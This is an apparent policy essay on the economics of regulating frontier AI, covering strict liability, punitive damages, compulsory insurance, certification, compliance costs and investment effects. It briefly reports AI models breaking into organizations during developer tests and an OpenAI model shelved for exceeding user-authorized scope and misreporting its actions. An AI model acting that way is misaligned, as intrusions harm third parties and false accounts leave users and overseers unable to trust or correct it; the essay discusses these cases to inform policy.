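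Liability is weak when the injured party is unlikely to sue. Two of the first three organizations that Claude broke into had not noticed, and learned of it because Anthropic looked and told them. Hugging Face did notice, and according to KQED it had shut the intrusion down days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. But it could not have sued OpenAI until OpenAI identified itself. If a developer keeps no records, or finds an incident and says nothing, the chance of a suit (q in Shavell's formula) may be close to zero. On Arnold and Llerena's reading, the state reporting laws arguably did not require disclosure in the Hugging Face case. Liability for harms like these therefore needs support from rules, in place before harm occurs, that require developers to keep logs, search them and tell the people affected.

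### Strict liability and punitive damages

Most accident law uses a negligence standard, under which a company pays for harm only if it was careless. Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which are already subject to strict liability because they are uncommon and dangerous even when done carefully.

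Replacing negligence with strict liability would matter most for decisions a court can't easily judge. In a negligence case, the court examines how carefully a company did something, but seldom whether it should have done it so often or at all. Shavell shows that companies then do too much of a dangerous activity, and he mentions research and development as something that is hard to bring into a negligence standard. A court might find that a developer ran each of its 500 hacking tests with reasonable care, and never consider whether it needed 500. Under strict liability the developer pays for the accidents from all 500, so it has a reason to consider how many it needs. Weil adds that negligence requires only established safety practices. Nobody has yet established practices that would make very capable models safe, and a strictly liable developer gains by inventing better ones.

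Ball objects that intelligence is involved in nearly everything people do, so the range of harms traceable to a model has no natural limit. The law generally doesn't make phone companies pay for fraud by phone, or power companies for crimes committed with electricity, though it does make a power company pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire. He also thinks any liability for misuse would amount to strict liability for open-weight models, because a plaintiff could always argue that the developer would have had more control if it had kept the weights. Weil replies that if AI brings benefits its makers don't get paid for, governments should subsidize those benefits directly and still make developers pay for the harm. They disagree most about misuse by customers. Ball already accepts liability for accidents in a developer's own tests, and the remaining question there is whether the victim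 should have to prove carelessness.

Strict liability makes a victim more likely to win but doesn't increase the amount a developer can pay. A court can correct for a low chance of suit by raising damages. Shavell's rule divides the harm by the chance of liability, so a developer with a 50% chance of being held liable would pay twice the harm. For the $1 trillion developer, that raises the saving from the precaution to $500 million, the same as society's gain. The saving doesn't change for the $10 billion developer, because it would already lose everything it had if held liable.

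Weil's answer is to charge developers for catastrophes that didn't happen. When a system does a moderate amount of damage in a way that suggests it could have done far more, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and tricks people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, which makes $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

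0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The developer can pay $2 billion but could not have paid $1 trillion.

The break-ins of 2026 look like cases of this kind, since the damage was small and the behavior suggested that worse was possible. To apply the plan to them, a jury would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe had been, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. In the clinical trial case, lowering the estimate from 0.2% to 0.02% would cut the punitive damages to $200 million, and raising it to 2% would increase them to $20 billion. Weil accepts that this is hard but argues that regulators need the same estimate to decide how strict a rule should be. That is true, but a regulator can amend a mistaken rule more easily than a company can recover $20 billion it has already paid.

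US courts also generally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they resist awards many times larger than the compensation, such as the 200-to-one ratio in the example. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

Weil acknowledges that the plan fails if catastrophes arrive without smaller accidents first. It is also less effective if only some dangerous systems cause smaller accidents first. Suppose one in ten systems with an expected harm of $2 billion causes a smaller accident that leads to a suit. Developers of such systems would then expect to pay an average of $200 million each, unless juries multiplied their awards by ten. Weil also sees a risk that developers will find cheap ways to prevent small accidents without making large ones less likely.

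Very large awards could also discourage developers from looking for incidents and reporting them. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, and two of the victims had noticed nothing. A company that might owe billions for each case it found would have a strong reason not to look. A legislature could reduce awards against developers that report themselves, or it could require developers to search, but a search requirement is a rule that applies before anyone has sued.

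### Compulsory insurance

The law could require a developer that can't pay for a disaster to insure against one. Weil would require coverage that grows with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. The developer could not deploy the model without an insurer willing to provide that coverage or investors willing to set aside enough money.

Insurance has to be compulsory because companies have little reason to buy it when their assets are worth less than the harm they might cause. Shavell (1986) studied such companies in *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

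Such a company gains little from a policy that mostly protects other people. Take the $10 billion developer again, before it adopts the precaution. Without insurance it expects to pay

1% × 50% × $10 billion = $50 million.

A fair premium for the full $100 billion would be

1% × 50% × $100 billion = $500 million,

ten times as much. No sensible manager would buy that policy voluntarily. If the law requires it, however, the $100 million precaution becomes worthwhile, because it halves the premium and saves $250 million. The small developer now makes the same choice as the one worth $1 trillion.

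Insurance encourages precautions only if the insurer can see whether the developer has taken them. Shavell explains that when insurers can't observe care, a company with full coverage has little reason to be careful, because the insurer pays for the harm and the premium stays the same. An AI insurer would need its own experts inside the developer to judge containment and training methods. Those experts would do much of what Amodei wants government examiners to do.

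The main objection is that nobody may be willing to sell the policy. Insurers set premiums from past claims, and there are hardly any for frontier AI. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers, day-care providers and many others unable to afford insurance, or in some cases to get it at all. Weil would regard a refusal as useful if the insurer had found the model too dangerous. But an insurer might also refuse to cover a safe model because it didn't know what to charge, and the developer still couldn't release it. The insurer must also have $100 billion to pay out, or a disaster would bankrupt both it and the developer, and victims could not recover their full losses.

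The US government dealt with this for nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires operators to buy insurance up to a limit and caps their liability at that limit. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung suggested the act as a possible model for AI. Weil disagrees because a cap removes the developer's reason to prevent the worst disasters, the ones he most wants prevented. He thinks the arrangement was easier to defend for nuclear plants because engineers know how to make them safe.

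Weil concedes that compulsory insurance is partly a form of regulation. It applies before any harm occurs, and someone has to measure a model's dangerous capabilities to decide how much coverage it needs, which raises the same difficulties as a capability-based trigger. His requirement starts when a developer deploys a model. To cover accidents like those of 2026, it would have to start earlier, when the developer first gives a model tools and lets it act.

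### Certification in exchange for protection from suits

Ball proposes that a government commission license private organizations to set safety and security standards and audit developers once a year. Developers that chose to join and earned a certificate would in return be protected from suits for injury or property damage caused by customers' misuse of their models. They would lose that protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Victims could still sue over a developer's own use of a model, so a certificate would not have protected OpenAI from a claim by Hugging Face.

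As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 proposed a similar exchange. The attorney general would have designated private organizations to certify AI models, and a developer could have used its certificate as a defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

Ball expects several certifiers to compete, which should keep costs down and encourage better auditing methods. The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient one. To prevent this, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's license, and all its clients would lose their protection at once. A developer would then have reason to avoid a certifier whose other clients were careless. But if most of the industry used the same certifier, the commission might hesitate to expose every leading developer to lawsuits because of one company's accident.

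Shavell's model suggests a deeper problem with a safe harbor. He notes that complying with a regulation does not normally protect a company from suits, and his calculations show that this can be sensible because the remaining threat of liability leads many companies to do more than the standard requires. With a safe harbor, a certified developer has no financial reason to do more, so the standard has to be higher, at $86 instead of $70 in his numerical example. The objection is much weaker where suits were too small a threat to affect anyone's spending, as in his case of companies with $60,000 and a 50% chance of suit, because the public then gives up very little by promising not to sue.

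But a promise not to sue is also worth very little to those companies. Suppose the certifier requires the $100 million precaution, and the $100 billion harm would come from customers' misuse. The $10 billion developer expects to pay only $50 million in damages if it stays out, so it stays out. The $1 trillion developer would take the precaution even if it stayed out, and would still expect to pay $250 million in damages. Joining saves it that $250 million without making it any more careful, and the victims lose the compensation they could otherwise have expected.

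A legislature could get small developers to participate by making certification compulsory for them, which would turn it into ordinary regulation. It could also limit what victims give up. Ball suggests the protection might apply only to incidents below some size, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that, a court could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let victims try to prove otherwise. The $1 trillion developer would still have some reason to do more than its certifier required, at least to prevent the largest harms.

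## What binding rules cost developers, and when models are withheld

A binding rule can cost a developer money in four ways. The developer needs staff, auditors and lawyers to write and check documents. It may have to change its product, for instance by adding filters that also block some harmless requests. It may have to delay the release. It also risks a penalty if it breaks the rule, even by mistake.

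These costs can differ greatly in size. Take Summit, the invented developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, and suppose its next model would add $2 billion a year:

| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork and audits | 15 staff at $400,000 each, $2 million for an auditor and $2 million for lawyers | $10 million a year |
| Changes to the product | New filters drive away customers who bring in 0.5% of revenue | $100 million a year |
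| Delay | The new model comes out 60 days later | $330 million in lost sales |
| Penalties | A 2% yearly chance of the EU's maximum fine, $600 million for Summit | $12 million a year |

Only the maximum fine comes from an actual law. Under these assumptions, delay costs 33 times as much as a year of paperwork, so an estimate that covers only paperwork could miss most of the burden. Laws that mainly require disclosure, like California's, cause little delay, but a law that lets the government block a release could cause a lot.

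Delay costs each developer less if its rivals have to wait too, because customers can't switch to a newer model elsewhere. This may help explain why the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace, "even at a cost", on the same day in September, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

### Estimates of compliance costs

The best-known official estimate of compliance costs under the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth about €170,000. Verification would cost the supplier another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the system's value. Companies using the system would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

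The Center for Data Innovation, which generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, published much higher figures that year. It calculated that a European company with €10 million in annual turnover could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system, and that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years.

Most of the €400,000 would go on a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. The Commission's supporting study estimated that creating one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 and maintaining it about €71,000 a year. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on that study, replied that many companies already have such procedures. They also said the study's highest figure, a 17% addition to the cost of an AI system, applied only to companies that did not already meet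 any of the requirements.

None of these estimates is for frontier developers. The Commission made its assessment before lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models, and four years before the code of practice existed. Scaling the figures up doesn't produce a useful estimate either. The upper figure for a high-risk system, €14,500, would pay one of Summit's compliance staff for about two weeks. For Sprout, the invented startup, 17% of the $280 million it spent on training would be about $48 million, more than its annual revenue.

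Companies' decisions about whether to sign the code of practice give some indirect evidence of its cost. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, presumably because they expected other ways of showing compliance to be more expensive or less certain. But their signing doesn't show that the code is cheap to follow, since a company that refuses to sign still has to meet the Act's requirements.

Official estimates of what the US state frontier laws cost businesses are also scarce, because the fiscal analysis of a state bill usually covers the government's own spending. California's privacy agency estimated business costs for a different set of rules, covering automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. Its initial estimate was $3.5 billion in the first year for about 52,000 businesses, or roughly $67,000 each, but it later narrowed the rules. Like the EU figures, this estimate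 mostly covers companies that use technology rather than companies that train frontier models.

The budget of the UK's AI Security Institute gives a rough idea of what thorough testing costs. The institute receives £80 million a year, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), and tests models from several developers. If Summit had to fund an institute of that size alone, it would spend roughly 0.5% of its revenue, but a startup could not afford to do so.

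### Fixed costs and regulatory capture

Suppose the full duties cost $10 million a year regardless of a company's size:

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Duties under the state frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | Basic duties only |
| $500 million | 2% | Basic duties, and full duties once revenue exceeds this figure |
| $20 billion | 0.05% | Full duties |

Presidential adviser David Sacks had such costs in mind when he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" on November 30. In the post, which VandeHei and Allen quote, he said big developers can absorb fixed costs, especially if their product is a single family of models. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, so he has an interest in startups, but his reasoning is sound if the same duties apply to every developer.

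Under the state laws, a company with $50 million in revenue would have only the basic duties. If these took a quarter of one employee's time, they would cost about $100,000, or 0.2% of revenue. A company with $600 million in revenue would be at a greater disadvantage, since compliance costs of $10 million would be 1.7% of its revenue and it competes with companies for which that cost is trivial. The revenue exemption therefore protects startups much better than it protects medium-sized challengers.

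Sacks mainly criticized a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted, which would set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he objects that leading models take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as much. That overstates the gap, because most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶. But at the chip prices used for Sprout, training a model with 10²⁵ operations costs only about $14 million, and the price is falling, so a threshold based on compute alone would soon cover many startups.

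Sacks had conceded in October that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Anthropic's June framework has such a limit, because its criteria also include a company's revenue and research spending. His warning that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley looks exaggerated if the bill keeps those criteria, though he would be right if Congress removed them.

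He also worries about the many small custom models that businesses make for themselves. Duties that apply to each model could indeed be expensive. At $50,000 per report, a company with 200 custom models would pay $10 million. Compute thresholds exempt most of these models. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. California's law is less clear, because its compute total includes both the original training and later changes. A startup that adapts a very large open-weight model might therefore count as a frontier developer, although its revenue would usually keep it in the category with lighter duties.

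Large companies can also benefit from a law by influencing what it requires. If a law copies the tests that Summit already runs, only its rivals have to spend more. Some supporters of regulation worry about this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doesn't want AI companies to police themselves. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise rejects leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI, along with President Trump's view that no regulation is needed. Revenue exemptions don't address this concern, since a law can exempt every startup and still favor one large developer over another.

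Delays hurt the leading developers most. If Summit had to wait 60 days before releasing a model, it would lose about $330 million in sales, while an exempt startup would gain two months to catch up. A company that only wanted to shut out startups would have little reason to propose such a rule, or to let the government block its training runs, as Amodei does. The rule could still protect a leader from its closest rivals, because they would have to wait as well.

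Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to government approval of models. Liability would spare startups most compliance costs until something went wrong, but it would do little to restrain those that could not pay the damages from a disaster.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and costs that developers already bear

The cost of a law to a developer is the difference between what the developer spends under the law and what it would have spent without it. If Summit would test a new model for 45 days without a law, a rule requiring 60 days adds 15 days. Using the figures above, those 15 days cost about $82 million in lost sales, compared with $330 million for the full 60 days.

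OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows how much a developer may give up without a legal order. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026, the month after GPT-6 Astra came out. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the new model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at handling tasks without human help.

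On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the new model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorized, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). These are serious faults in a model meant to work alone, because the user isn't watching and relies on the model's account of what it did.

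No US law required OpenAI to get permission before releasing the model. California could have fined OpenAI up to $1 million for a release that broke the company's own safety framework, but that is tiny compared with the sales at stake. A rule against releasing models with such faults would therefore have added almost nothing to what OpenAI gave up. Its customers also soon got a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

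OpenAI had already paused frontier training that summer, after the attack on Hugging Face, and moved resources to safety, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The company's own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, also cites early evidence that a coming Astra model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking. The company's new measures included more secure research environments and wider monitoring of models' written reasoning. OpenAI later said the pause had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

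OpenAI showed this restraint after an embarrassing incident, with lawmakers and customers watching, and may want to be less careful in a calmer year. A law requiring the same restraint would remove that choice. This would burden the developer, even if the burden never showed up in its accounts, but it may be the law's main benefit to the public.

A law can also force a careful developer to change how it works. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A regulator that required different tests or records might make OpenAI do some of this work twice without making its models safer. Legislators could avoid much of the duplication by accepting one test report for several laws.

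### Products that reached Europe late

Technology companies have delayed several AI products in the EU, either blaming its laws or responding to intervention by regulators. Most of the well-known cases involve the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, or the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest platforms to give competitors fairer access to their products.

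| Product | Law and explanation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | GDPR. The Irish regulator said Google had not given it enough information about privacy | Reached the EU in July 2023, about four months after its US launch |
| Meta AI, an assistant | GDPR. Meta paused the launch in June 2024 after the Irish regulator asked it to delay training on users' posts | Arrived in March 2025 with fewer features |
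| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | DMA. Apple said the law could force it to weaken privacy and security | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after its US launch |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Meta cited unpredictable regulation, and data protection in particular | The licenses of September 2024 and April 2025 excluded companies and individuals based in the EU |
| Live translation on Apple's AirPods | DMA. Apple said it needed time to meet rules on working with competitors' devices | Arrived in December 2025, about three months late |

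Four of the five products eventually arrived, so delay was more common than refusal. The exception is Llama, an open-weight model. Meta earned nothing directly from each European download, so it had less to lose by withholding Llama than by withholding a paid product.

Apple's explanation does not prove that the DMA caused these delays. Apple was fighting the law at the time, and a missing feature may turn customers against a regulator. The evidence is stronger for Bard and Meta AI, because the Irish regulator confirmed that it had intervened.

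None of these companies blamed the AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk. Those rules first applied in August 2025, after every case in the table except the AirPods. The cases therefore show that regulation can delay AI products, but are weak evidence about safety rules for frontier models. Privacy and competition rules can require a separate European version of a product, but a test of whether a model helps novices build weapons gives the same result in every country, so a developer can run it just once. A safety rule would cause a longer delay mainly if a regulator was slow to respond or the model failed the test.

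### Whether a British law would cost access

On December 6, 2026, the UK's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal requirement for independent testing of frontier models before release. The day before, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for such testing to become an established part of AI development, including for open-weight models. Reynolds told the BBC that the problem would be if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models", according to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026).

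One of Reynolds's reasons is that much of the race is between the United States and China, so no single country could pass an effective law. Another is that having rules but no companies to regulate would be as bad as having all the companies and no rules. He also thinks Britain needs advanced models to protect itself from the dangers that other advanced models create, Business Quarter reports. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that dealing with the risks is "not as easy" as passing a law. His position is firmer than that of the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who said in August that the government would consider compulsory testing before deployment if it was needed, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

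Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about the law. His committee accepts that most of the companies building the most advanced models are outside British jurisdiction. Britain can't stop those companies from training a model abroad, but it can refuse to let them sell it in Britain. It already sets safety standards for imported cars without having any authority over factories in Japan, and the EU already places duties on American developers that offer models in the EU.

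However, a rule on sales has limits. On November 30, in an exchange published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Byrne asked the prime minister about companies that use AI to improve AI without human involvement. This work happens inside the company, often abroad and before anything goes on sale. Parliament could make sales conditional on how the developer tests and contains its internal models, much as drug regulators inspect foreign factories. But that condition would not bind a developer that never sold the model in Britain.

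Reynolds and Byrne therefore disagree mainly about whether developers would accept the terms or leave, which depends largely on the size of the market. A developer will usually stay if its profit from a country exceeds the cost of that country's rules. Suppose Summit makes 4% of its sales in Britain and 20% in the EU, and keeps half of this revenue after paying to serve customers. Britain is then worth $400 million a year to Summit, and the EU $2 billion.

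| Duty | Cost in Britain | Decision in Britain | Cost in the EU | Decision in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and tests | $10 million a year | Stay | $10 million a year | Stay |
| A 60-day wait before local release | $13 million in lost sales | Stay | $66 million in lost sales | Stay |
| A 25% yearly chance of a fine of 10% of worldwide revenue | $500 million a year | Leave | $500 million a year | Stay |

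These shares and costs are invented, but on these figures a testing requirement alone would probably not drive Summit out of Britain. Summit would be more likely to delay its British launch, because it could release the model elsewhere first. Large fines based on worldwide revenue are a greater risk for a small market, because a company would face the same fine there as in a large market but earn less profit. Sprout would leave much more readily, because it could not justify $10 million of tests for British sales of only $1.6 million a year. An exemption for small companies would therefore protect Britain's access to their models as well as the companies themselves.

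OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice instead of leaving, which gives Byrne's view some support. But the EU has more than six times Britain's population, so the same companies might bargain harder with the British government.

If a model were withheld, Britain could also lose more than its developer would. Byrne's committee cites estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that imply AI could add up to £38 billion to British output each year for a decade. If Britain got all of AI's benefits three months late, output would be up to £9.5 billion lower than otherwise. Losing only the newest models would reduce output by much less, because British companies could keep using older ones. The committee adds that people won't adopt AI they don't trust, so having no rules could also reduce the gain.

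Reynolds's argument is more persuasive when applied to the AI Security Institute's early access to models. Officials fear that creating a new regulator could make the institute lose that access, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. A developer earns nothing directly from this testing and could stop cooperating while continuing to sell in Britain. The institute recently found that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours, the kind of warning the government would not want to lose. But developers can already withdraw voluntary access at any time. A statute could make access a condition of selling the model in Britain, which would work as long as the developer valued the British market more than keeping the testers out.

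Britain would have more bargaining power as part of a group, and the Manchester Compact, the agreement it hopes to reach through the G20, could create one. If Britain and the EU required the same tests, Summit would risk $2.4 billion a year by refusing them, six times what it would risk in Britain alone. Burnham has kept open the option of domestic protections before the talks end.

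## Whether regulation drives investment away

A developer can accept a country's rules and keep selling there, but build its next laboratory elsewhere. Investors can also fund a competitor abroad. These shifts are hard to observe because funding rises and falls for many reasons and nobody records the deals that a law prevented. Economists therefore compare places that have the law with similar places that don't.

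### Difference-in-differences

The standard method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose investors made 100 deals a month in one region before a new law and 80 afterwards, while deals in a region without the law fell from 100 to 95. The second region suggests that the first would have lost five deals anyway, so the estimated effect of the law is

(80 − 100) − (95 − 100) = −15 deals a month.

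The method assumes that the two regions would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers can check whether they moved together before the law, but they can't observe what would have happened afterwards without it. If an unrelated boom began in the second region just as the law took effect in the first, the estimate would wrongly include the resulting gap as an effect of the law.

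The method also exaggerates the loss when deals move from one region to the other. Suppose each region would have had 90 deals without the law, and the law moves ten from the regulated region to the other. The regulated region then has 80 deals and the other has 100, so the method estimates a loss of 20, even though the regulated region lost only ten and the total number of deals worldwide did not change.

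### Startup funding after the GDPR

The EU adopted its data protection law, the GDPR, in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) used difference-in-differences to compare funding for young technology companies in Europe and the United States.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) studied 21,726 deals from July 2017 to September 2018. It found that after GDPR enforcement began, the number of European deals fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average deal shrank by 39.6%. The later, published version of the study covers January 2014 to April 2019 and finds 26.1% fewer European deals a month, according to the journal publisher's summary, *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European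 Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (INFORMS, 2021).

The effect was larger among companies that the law was most likely to burden. Deals fell by about 31% for companies that relied heavily on data and by 34% for early-stage companies. Comparing Europe with the rest of the world gave similar results, so an American boom can't be the whole explanation. Investors reacted much less to the law's adoption in 2016 than to its enforcement two years later.

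The figures for deal size are less reliable than those for the number of deals. In the early version, the average deal was about $22 million, but half of the European deals were for $1.42 million or less, so a few very large deals could greatly change the average. The study also covers less than a year of enforcement, and the effect was strongest in the first six months. Wagman had support from Data Catalyst, a research group whose institute, DCI, conceded in a press release that the long-run effect was unclear.

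A follow-up paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), addressed some of these doubts by adding a third comparison, between industries that use a lot of personal data and industries that don't. Suppose that deals in Europe fell by 15 relative to the United States in data-heavy industries, and by five in other industries. The five probably reflect something other than privacy rules, such as a weak European economy, so the estimated loss from the rules is ten.

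Jin and colleagues found that funding rounds in Europe with American investors but no European ones fell by 19.2% in data-heavy industries, relative to the comparison groups. American investors also became less likely to lead a group of investors or to invest alone, the roles in which an investor does most of the work of evaluating a company.

Some of the change in American venture investment after the GDPR may have had other causes. A graph in NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) shows American investors' monthly deals in American companies rising from about 200 in 2014 to about 350 after the GDPR took effect, while their deals in European companies fell from about 80 to 50. But European investors also made fewer deals in American companies, which European privacy rules do not easily explain.

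These are the best studies of how a digital law affects investment, and they are strong evidence that regulation can drive investors away. They are less informative about frontier developers. The GDPR did most harm to companies less than three years old, many of which sold advertising or services based on personal data. It applied to companies of all sizes and changed how they could use that data. California's law, by contrast, imposes its full duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and mostly requires developers to publish documents.

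The closest parallel is a young European developer that needs American investors to compete with the leaders. The effect on the leaders themselves could even be the opposite. Jia and colleagues cite theoretical work in which higher compliance costs for small companies shift innovation to established ones.

### App developers after the GDPR

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR caused about a third of the apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps halved in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the benefit users get from apps, beyond what they pay for them, falls by about a third in the long run. Developers often can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a law that discourages many unpromising apps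 will also prevent a few very popular ones.

The estimate of exits is open to serious doubt. In a response published by the University of Oxford (2022), Kollnig and Binns argue that the study has no control group and probably overestimates the exits. They think other changes to the store may explain the exits better. For instance, if Google removed many old apps in 2018 for its own reasons, anyone simply comparing the numbers before and after would wrongly attribute those removals to the GDPR. A good control group is hard to find because most apps on a worldwide store are available to Europeans and so are covered by the law.

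Even if the figures are right, apps are different from frontier models. Someone whose app earns $500 a year will withdraw it if compliance costs $1,000, but a developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model won't abandon it over a $50,000 report. The result is more relevant to the thousands of small companies that build products on frontier models. If a law on developers created paperwork for those companies too, many marginal products might disappear.

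### French firms with 49 employees

The GDPR applied to nearly everyone at once, but when a rule has a size threshold, researchers can compare companies on either side of it. In France, a company with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen, 2023) used this threshold to study how regulation affects patents.

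Aghion and colleagues first found that companies just below 50 employees were less likely to innovate than the general pattern would predict. Those companies might differ in other ways, so the researchers also examined how each company responded when demand grew in the foreign markets to which it already exported. Companies generally innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less, apparently because growth would have brought them under the rules.

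The researchers then used an economic model to estimate that, overall, the rules acted like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduced innovation in France by about 5.7%, enough to lower annual economic growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss came from larger companies innovating less, and only a small part from companies staying small. The rules deterred minor improvements but not major inventions, because a company that was going to cross the threshold anyway had reason to try for something big enough to justify the cost.

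The French rules resemble the revenue thresholds in the American state laws, but a fast-growing AI developer can't stay below a threshold as easily as a French manufacturer can stay at 49 employees for years. A developer whose sales double every year goes from $450 million to $500 million in about eight weeks, and it could stay below the threshold only by turning customers away.

The burden can also be larger or smaller than in France. Suppose the full duties cost $10 million a year and a developer keeps 20% of its revenue as profit:

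| Annual revenue | Annual profit | Cost as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $100 million | 10% |
| $1.9 billion | $380 million | 2.6% |
| $20 billion | $4 billion | 0.25% |

On these invented figures, a company with $1.9 billion in revenue bears about the same burden as the French firms. A company that has just crossed the threshold bears nearly four times as much, so the study supports phasing in duties as revenue grows. The study gives little reason to expect the largest developers to cut back on research because of paperwork. A rule that delayed their releases would cost them far more, but the French study doesn't cover that kind of rule.

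### The Porter hypothesis

Regulation might also encourage innovation. In 1991 the business scholar Michael Porter argued that environmental rules can push companies to find better methods, and that the savings may exceed the cost of complying. For example, a factory that has to stop releasing a solvent might find a way to reuse it, and so spend less on solvent.

Economists divide this claim into a weak version, that regulation leads to more innovation of some kind, and a strong version, that it makes companies more profitable. Early evidence on the weak version was mixed. Jia and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer, which found little evidence that industries with higher compliance costs applied for more patents. A 2013 review by Stefan Ambec and colleagues, *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, found fairly good support for the weak version and mixed results for the strong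 one.

The evidence on labor rules is also mixed. Aghion and colleagues discuss research in which US states that made it harder to fire people saw more innovation, possibly because employees could work on new ideas without fearing dismissal. In a study of Spain, by contrast, innovation rose after the government relaxed a rule that applied only to companies above a certain size.

The weak version seems plausible for frontier AI. A duty to contain models during testing would create demand for better isolation and monitoring software, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of services that check whether AI is safe. These would be innovations, but the engineers who build them would have less time to make models more capable.

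The strong version is harder to believe, because it depends on companies having overlooked improvements that would have paid for themselves. A factory whose managers rarely think about solvents may well have missed some. Frontier developers are less likely to have done so, because they already spend billions of dollars looking for ways to improve their models, including making them more obedient and honest, which customers want anyway. Regulation is more likely to help where no company gains by acting alone. For example, all developers might benefit from a common test that customers trust, but each may wait for another to pay for it.

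### Europe's funding gap

Europe has stricter digital laws than the United States and much less AI investment, and many people in the industry blame the laws. Vestbee, a startup news site, reported that more than thirty founders and investors signed an open letter in mid-2025 saying the AI Act would "discourage investment, and ultimately leave Europe behind." Some startups also warn that companies will move research and model training to countries with looser rules, according to European Generation. The signatories know how investors make decisions, but they also had an interest in lighter rules.

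The other explanation is that Europe lacks the money, customers and energy that a frontier developer needs. *GDPR and Home Bias* reports that EU venture capital funds, which invest in young companies, have raised about $794 billion less than American ones since 2013. The United States has had 137 funds larger than $1 billion, compared with 11 in the EU. Safe Superintelligence had raised $7 billion by August 2026. A $1 billion fund split evenly among 20 companies has only $50 million for each, so few European funds could lead a round on that scale.

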